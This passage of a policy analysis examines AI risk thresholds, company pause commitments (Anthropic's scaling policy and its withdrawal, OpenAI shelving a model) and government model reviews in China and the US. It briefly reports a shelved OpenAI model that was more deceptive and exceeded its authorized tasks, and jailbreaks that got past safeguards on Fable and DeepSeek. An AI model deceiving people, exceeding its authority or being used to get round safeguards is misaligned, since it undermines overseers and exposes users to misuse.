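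This uncertainty is the main objection to risk thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues accept it. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company that wants to proceed has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. Despite these problems, a limit set in advance is useful because it stops a company from first learning the risk and then deciding that it is acceptable.

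Jackson and colleagues describe two more formal methods. One breaks an attack into steps, uses expert estimates of how much AI changes the chance of success at each step, and runs many simulations to get a range of likely damage. The other uses a network of causes, including defenses, to estimate the probability of crossing a threshold that would trigger a pause or an audit. Both depend heavily on expert guesses. Most current models also treat these estimates as independent, though even ten estimates form 45 pairs that might be related.

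The EU's code of practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining the term, and experts do not agree on what would qualify. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline that Parliament keeps updated.

### How small risks add up

A risk that looks acceptable for one model can become large over many. Suppose a licensing agency approves 20 models a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over ten years it approves 200 models. The chance that none causes a catastrophe is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one is about 18%. To keep the ten-year total below 1%, the agency would have to limit the risk from each model to about 1 in 20,000.

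The calculation assumes that the models fail independently. If they all shared a hidden flaw, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be lower than 18%, but several models might fail together. It also assumes that the agency's estimate is right. If the true chance were 1 in 100 for each model, the ten-year risk would be 87%.

The agency would discover such a mistake from experience far too late. To be 95% confident from the record alone that the risk was below 1 in 1,000, it would need to see about 3,000 models without a catastrophe, which would take 150 years at this rate. An airline regulator can learn from millions of flights, and most accidents leave the rest of the industry intact. An AI regulator would have to rely much more on its understanding of how models fail.

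The agency would also have to decide whether each limit covers one danger or several combined. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the sum of the three. If a developer could accept a 1 in 10,000 risk for each of the four dangers in the EU's code of practice, the total could come to 4 in 10,000.

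A new model's risk can be compared with the risk in a world without AI or with the risk from models already in use. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies can include their competitors' models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Twenty new models in a year could each pass such a test while the overall risk kept growing. A limit on the risk from each model therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the total risk.

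### Red lines and intolerable risk

Some people argue that certain risks are intolerable, meaning that no benefit or safeguard could justify taking them. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines follow this reasoning and ban the weapons rather than only regulating their use. A red line for AI is a similar ban. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 campaign with signatories from around the world, asks for clear and verifiable limits on risks that everyone should consider unacceptable.

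Official commitments have been weaker. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". This wording lets a company continue if it believes its safeguards are good enough, whereas an absolute red line would require it to stop.

A red line can apply to what a model is able to do or to what people do with it. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons restricts conduct, and governments could agree on it without measuring any model's abilities. A ban on models that could help start a pandemic depends on the same error-prone tests as any other capability threshold. Calling the limit a red line does not make it more precise, and a complete ban makes errors more serious because a company cannot respond by adding safeguards.

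### Stopping too early and stopping too late

Any threshold will sometimes stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Lowering it stops more harmless models but lets fewer dangerous ones through, so regulators have to decide which mistake is worse.

A false alarm delays any benefits from the model. If the model would have helped to develop medicines, people could die waiting for them, as they did with timolol. Repeated false alarms would also make companies and the public less willing to obey the next alarm. But the developer usually still has its plans, staff and chips, so it can resume once the regulator admits the mistake.

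A failure to stop in time may be impossible to correct. Barnett writes that although training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, the finished model can run on a handful. Its weights fit in about a terabyte, roughly what an ordinary laptop drive holds, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore considers it almost impossible to reverse the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, or the discovery of more efficient training methods. By comparison, governments could still undo a refusal to accept inspections or a period of strong industry influence.

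Barnett concludes that governments should act cautiously because they may not recognize the point of no return when they reach it. The argument is strong for models that could cause irreversible harm, but Barnett's definition of a dangerous model is very broad. It includes models that someone could modify to help build a more dangerous one, so applying it strictly could stop much ordinary research. Barnett's practical recommendation is the narrower one that governments preserve the ability to stop later, which would cost much less than stopping now.

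### Why automated research is the hardest case

Ralston's proposed halt would apply to AI that rapidly improves itself. A threshold for this ability is harder to write than one for weapons, because a system that crosses it may do no direct harm. The danger comes from the models it helps to create. Barnett thinks companies would be especially tempted to build such a system, since its danger is less obvious and its commercial value is high.

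Automation also increases gradually, without a natural stopping point. One option is to measure the share of research tasks that AI does, but this can be very misleading, because going from 90% to 99% could matter far more than the first 50%. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit would be ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times.

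Measuring the speed of research directly would be better, but nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI. Progress also depends on how many chips the company has, how talented its staff are and whether its experiments happen to work, so a sudden improvement might come from automation or from a single good idea. The company would hold most of the evidence, and a regulator might not see it for months.

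Crossing this threshold could also make the other thresholds less useful. An AI system that discovers better training methods reduces the computation needed to train the next dangerous model, and it can do some of this research without a large training run. Restrictions on human researchers would then achieve much less. If progress accelerated, tests that were frequent enough one year might be too infrequent the next.

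A more practical rule might limit what AI systems have permission to do. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a possible US government project to build very advanced AI, and proposes that its board set red lines on the systems' authority and require closer oversight as research speeds up. For example, an AI system might need a named person's approval to begin a large training run. Inspectors could check for this approval in the project's records. But the rule would not measure how capable the system was, and it would fail if the person approved every request without understanding it.

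### What measurement leaves to judgment

Measurement can show roughly how much computation a company used and whether a model completed a task under given conditions. Trials with enough volunteers can show how much a model helps beginners. Better data on attacks and near misses would narrow the estimates of risk, but estimates for events that have never happened would remain very uncertain.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable requires value judgments that experiments can't settle. Koessler and colleagues identify three: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing a risk, and how cautious to be when estimates are uncertain. People also disagree about how much weight to give future generations, which matters a great deal if a catastrophe could be permanent.

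Most regulators in other industries appear to have copied their risk limits from another industry or country. Their limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. American nuclear regulators compared reactors with coal plants. Maritime regulators estimated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. This method would work poorly for AI, because revenue leaves out many benefits, such as advances in basic science.

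Companies already make these judgments whenever they decide to train or release a model, usually without stating the risk they have accepted. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more right to make them, since the public would bear much of any harm. The US nuclear regulator consulted the public when it set its safety goals in the early 1980s, and an AI regulator could do the same before setting a risk threshold.

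## What companies promised about stopping, and what they did

Several AI companies set their own stopping points before any government imposed one. Their policies, later changes to those policies and their decisions about particular models are the best evidence of how voluntary promises hold up under competition. This evidence is limited because the companies control most of the information about what they did.

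### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place or stop until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He hoped that people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could still agree on what a company should do if it did.

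Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to meet the third level, ASL-3, which included filters to block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft. If Anthropic could not meet the required level in time, it would pause. It later called the policy a public promise not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

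Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. The first version let Anthropic loosen its own rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could do so if a competitor had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. So in principle every promise in the policy depended on what other companies did, but the exception was in a footnote and many readers took the promise to pause as firm.

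After the first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The lapses do look minor, but the company both judged them and wrote the revised rule.

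In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place as a precaution. The same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones controlled by a foreign state.

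Karnofsky believes the company would not have blocked dangerous answers as reliably without the policy's written requirement, because the work involved many teams with other priorities. This is an insider's judgment, but it is plausible. The promise worked when the company could keep it at what it called reasonable cost (Anthropic 2026).

### The Seoul commitments and the scoring of company policies

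At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below them. More companies signed later. Because the promise covers development as well as deployment, it is on paper a commitment to halt. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody can enforce the promise.

The signatories also agreed to publish their policies, usually called safety frameworks. Twelve companies had done so when the frameworks were assessed in 2025, but six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, deducting marks for phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers, from SaferAI, based the criteria on risk management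 in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal without inventing anything. One criterion asked whether the company had a clear policy of stopping development when its safeguards fell short. Nobody scored above 50%, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. Four companies shared the top mark:

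| Company | Total score | Promise about stopping | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | Pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording about models already in use |
| OpenAI | 33% | Halt further development at the "critical" capability level | No promise to withdraw a model already in use |
| Meta | 21% | Stop development if safeguards fail | Covers only models that "uniquely enable" an attack |
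| xAI | 16% | "May" temporarily shut down a system | Leaves the decision to the company |

A mark of 50% means that a framework covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps. It does not measure how likely the company is to stop. This was the highest mark, and xAI received it for a sentence that says only what the company "may" do. The scoring also involved judgment, and SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework.

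The larger problem is that the scores measure documents, and Stelling and colleagues give an example of how far conduct can differ from them. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, a model whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's limits. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI had also promised to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

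OpenAI's framework set two capability levels, "high" and "critical", and said the company would halt development at the critical level until it had adequate safeguards. Executives made the final decision and could accept any remaining risk, even without input from the company's safety advisory group, but the board of directors could reverse their decisions. Google DeepMind made no comparably firm promise. Version 3.0 of its framework replaced the names of its three safety councils, which version 2.0 had listed, with the phrase "appropriate governance function". In version 2.0, the threshold for automated AI research included the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress, but version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration.

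Both companies' frameworks let them consider competitors when judging whether a risk is acceptable. This is the baseline problem that Koessler and colleagues warned about. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

### How Anthropic removed its promise to pause

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold in the company's policy, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The company admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

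The new policy dropped Anthropic's promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also merged two thresholds for automated research into one, set at the higher level. The old policy required Anthropic, if a model reached the lower level, to make a formal case that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. That requirement disappeared just as the company was finding it difficult to rule out that its models had reached that level. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, denied that any immediate danger had prompted it and said he wished it had happened much sooner. But he also wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the old policy's higher thresholds within two years.

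Anthropic replaced the promise with separate statements of what it would do itself and what it thought the whole industry should do. For example, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of the most capable models protect them from theft at roughly RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level unilaterally, but it does promise to keep its ASL-3 safeguards and to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at similar cost.

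Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. The roadmap lists nonbinding goals on which the company grades itself. The Risk Reports cover models in public use and any internal models that add significant risk, and they must explain why the company decided to proceed. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances, but in April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request more reviews. That month Anthropic also confirmed in writing that it remained free, but not obliged, to pause whenever it saw fit.

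So far Anthropic appears to be keeping these lighter commitments. It published a Risk Report in August 2026, and according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. But it chose these goals partly because it thought it could meet them, so success shows less than it would have under the old policy.

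#### The reasons for the change

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. It conceded that this had not yet happened.

It also gave reasons from its experience with the old policy. It had expected capability thresholds to give clear warnings that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle whether it was, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, the US government had shown little interest in strict rules. The safeguards for later levels also looked unattainable, since RAND had concluded that its highest security level was not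 currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky also argued that the old policy gave anyone assessing a model a strong reason to conclude that it had not crossed the threshold for the next level. Employees understood that level to require protection against state-backed attackers, and he saw no way to achieve this in the time available without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. He expected risk reports to be more honest if an unwelcome finding no longer forced the company to stop.

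This is a serious point, and it applies to any rule that lets a company decide whether it has triggered its own penalty. Anthropic removed the conflict of interest by removing the penalty, but a government could instead have someone else make the assessment.

Karnofsky also said that a voluntary pause by one company had never been a main goal of these policies. He thought a pause in the political climate of early 2026 would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its rivals raise money. He did not rule out a future pause, but had little confidence that anyone could define the right circumstances for one in advance.

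#### What critics concluded

Many people in AI safety saw the change as a broken promise. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding, and that people had chosen jobs partly because of it. They thought that a policy the company could rewrite whenever it became inconvenient had never been a commitment. Others pointed out that Karnofsky himself had earlier described if-then commitments as including delays to development where necessary.

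Williams and Freund were less critical. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they thought that removing the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model, because breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action. They did not think disclosing a high risk in a report would have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

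The critics are right that Anthropic's promise was not binding. Anthropic withdrew it after 29 months, before it had required an expensive pause. We can infer little from this about what the company would have done in an emergency, but it is strong evidence that a company can drop a voluntary commitment once it expects the commitment to be costly. California law now adds some pressure, with fines of up to $1 million for companies that violate their own frameworks, but this does little to preserve a promise that a company is free to remove from its framework.

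### Models that companies held back

Companies have also delayed or limited models without a binding promise to do so. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organizations, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic's scaling policy did not call for this, and version 3.0 of the policy had dropped its references to cyber operations two months earlier. The decision kept a dangerous tool from the general public, but it came after Anthropic had built the model.

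OpenAI made a similar decision in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

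This is the clearest known case of a leading company canceling a launch because of how a model behaved in tests, and OpenAI did it at a time of intense competition. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to cancel, since customers don't want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The gap was also short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

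Mills reported in Axios on November 24, 2026, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, though some thought the problems were fixable. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Both answers leave the decision with the company. The employees know more than outsiders do, but they spoke anonymously, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues.

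Six days later, Anthropic announced delays of its own. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. It had also limited internal use of one model while it improved monitoring. This limit goes further than the Mythos decision because it restricts what the company's own staff can do.

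Press accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed for a further six weeks. Johnson describes a delayed release, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. If Nolan is right, this was a short halt to development, which is much rarer than a late release. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to working on safety and security.

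The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but a six-week delay evidently did not frighten shareholders. This is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would accept a two-year delay.

Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days. Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in Anthropic's old policy, which would have stopped work whenever the safeguards for a particular model were not ready.

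Amodei argues that such examples push other companies to behave better, because talented candidates choose the more responsible employer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. If he is right, Anthropic's example would not make up for how much the company speeds up the race.

These cases show that safety tests can change a company's plans and that a leading developer can hold back a model for weeks and stay in business. They don't show how often either happens. Outsiders know about the launch OpenAI canceled, but not about any models that performed just as badly and were used anyway, perhaps only inside the company. A company can also present an ordinary engineering delay as caution. Admissions that embarrass a company, such as Anthropic's statement that it cannot commit to its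 own recommendations, are more informative than announcements that improve its reputation.

Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing cases. Staff from METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. How much the public learns will depend on what these evaluators are allowed to publish. Stelling and colleagues examined the twelve frameworks and found that no company had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

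## Government approval of AI models in practice: China and the United States

In China and the United States, companies have not always been free to decide for themselves whether to release a model. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have needed government approval before opening a chatbot to the public. The US government began to intervene in releases in June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

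### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot. The company must also file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The filing works much like a license, although it is formally only a notice. Provincial officials examine the application before the national office does and can send it back, and the company waits for its filing number before it launches.

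A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, specifies the tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company checks at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It also writes at least 2,000 test questions and tests the model on a random sample of at least 1,000. The model must answer 90% acceptably.

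The model must refuse at least 95% of another set of questions, which it is not supposed to answer. But it may refuse no more than 5% of a set of legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese politics, history and religion, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive topic.

As in Canada's scoring system, good results in one area can make up for very poor results in another. For some risks, only 20 of the 2,000 questions are required, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten on each of those risks. A model could answer all ten badly and still score 99%. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025 but kept its basic approach.

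China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the number has grown since. Products that only use a registered model go through a lighter local procedure. The first approvals came about two weeks after the rules took effect, but later ones often took months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first review for reasons that were not very clear, and that the company had to guess what to change before it passed.

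The rules do not cover research, internal deployment or services offered only abroad. A Chinese company can therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without review under this system. TC260-003 advises companies to watch for models that could copy themselves, deceive people or help make biological weapons, but it includes no test for these abilities.

A 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, found that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. CAISI belongs to a government that is a rival of China's, and it tested downloaded copies without the filters on DeepSeek's own service. Even so, a service registered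 in China can evidently use a model with weak protection against serious misuse.

### The American order of June 2

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a review of the most capable models. The National Security Agency would decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model" based on classified tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners received the model, and to help officials choose which partners would get it early. The order does not mention tests for biological weapons or loss of control.

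Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The final text disclaims that idea, but less firmly than the administration later suggested. The section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license, but another section preserves federal agencies' existing legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

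On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that defend software. Anthropic had chosen a similar restriction for its first Mythos model in April.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both versions for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the department's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

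The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get dangerous cyber help from Fable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could write the one working attack in the report. The government has not published evidence that would settle the disagreement.

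The Commerce Department let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls completely on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials made any of this a condition for lifting the controls.

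#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. An earlier legal memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, listed export controls among the more promising existing powers for overseeing AI but concluded that a complete licensing system would need a new law.

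American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but someone who uses Fable receives answers, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers, but the rule for exports inside the country exempts object code, even though skilled programmers can partly reconstruct the original program from it.

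The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible because some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. That argument would support blocking those answers better than blocking the whole model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it. The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights than for ordinary users. A legal technology company sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

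### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 in late June. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to around 20 companies on June 26.

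OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* states that the model had not reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, at which the company's own framework requires a halt to development. The government therefore asked for more caution than OpenAI's published rules required. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and objected to making such a process permanent, partly because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems. According to Fortune (2026), the company described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

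CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced a public release for July 9, after what it described as a green light from the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

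A White House official denied that the government had given any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios in *Scoop* (2026). The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But about a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

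### The unpublished framework and the accord

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that unclassified documents do not have to be broadcast to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

Outsiders know about the US framework mostly from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but that it does not clearly define either condition. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. Officials from several agencies would review it in a secure setting, where the developer's employees would have limited access.

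Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. That excludes the strongest Chinese models, which worry American officials most. It also leaves American open-weight developers unsure whether they could submit a model, and some fear that customers will prefer products that look government-approved. People in the industry also told Semafor, in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), that companies outside the briefings might not participate because they know too little about the process. On September 9, a coalition organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy group in Washington, asked Trump to publish the framework.

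On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a broader accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes its main promises as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The accord is voluntary, or "morally binding" in a phrase quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Basu was more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), interpreting the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

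How much the audits achieve will depend on who chooses the auditors and what the auditors have to check. New York's audits of hiring software were weak on both points.

### Is this licensing without a statute?

In August, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. Commerce had shown that it could remove a model from the market. Two weeks later OpenAI, knowing what had happened to Anthropic, accepted a request to limit its launch. The Center concluded that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, has also called it a "de facto licensing regime", so the complaint does not come only from Trump's political opponents.

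The administration replies that companies choose whether to take part and when to release. This is true of the framework as written, and no law required OpenAI to wait. But it does not fit Anthropic's case, because from June 12 to June 30 the company needed a government license to let any foreign national use its models. For OpenAI, the Center's argument is persuasive but rests on inference, because the company might also have agreed because it wanted to keep good relations with officials or shared some of their concerns. The main uncertainty is what the government could do to a developer that declined a review, and the June letter gives developers good reason not to decline one.

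The Center wants the government to keep this power. It accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and asks Congress to authorize temporary restrictions subject to public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a law makes the process clear and fair. Several bills before Congress would give approval a basis in statute.

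### Speed, secrecy and appeal

Both American cases moved quickly. Anthropic's models were unavailable to the public for less than three weeks, and OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days. Even a full 30-day review would take only about a twelfth of the longest lead any AI company had held when Salvador wrote. But cabinet secretaries took part in the talks with OpenAI, and the government was dealing with only two companies. It might be much slower with a dozen models to review at once.

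The lack of warning probably hurt customers more than the length of the delay. Businesses had to find every internal tool that might send requests to Fable. Five Democratic senators warned in a letter that such surprises would drive customers to Chinese models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons.

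Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers might learn something useful. But this does not justify hiding the procedures for making and challenging decisions. Even China's regulator, which is not known for openness, uses published pass marks, although companies cannot always find out why they failed.

The senators asked whether an affected company would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, and an appeal. Going to court would be difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A company would probably have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, and even a successful lawsuit might outlast the restriction it challenged. The June order was prompt, but it appears weak on three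 other conditions that Mark and Scher describe for licenses that restrict speech: clear standards, access to a court, and justification.

### The risk of political favor

The US government had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the Pentagon's earlier decision to expel the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the government sent OpenAI a request rather than an order.

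According to Sacks, officials used force only because Anthropic had refused a request. If so, there is an innocent explanation for why the two companies fared differently. Outsiders cannot choose between these explanations without the correspondence from before June 12. The secrecy therefore damages the government's position even if it acted fairly, because it has no public standard to point to.

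The Center for American Progress imagines worse abuses, though it offers no evidence that they have happened. A president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay a company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. Even an honest administration would be tempted under these rules, because early access is valuable, officials help decide who gets it, and nobody outside the process can see the list of recipients.

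### Evidence of a safety benefit

The best evidence that the American interventions made anyone safer is Anthropic's new classifier. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is right that the blocked technique gave attackers only what they could get from weaker models, the classifier's benefit was small. The halt also took Mythos away from organizations that were using it to defend software. OpenAI's changes may have mattered more, but outsiders cannot judge them because neither OpenAI nor the government has described them.

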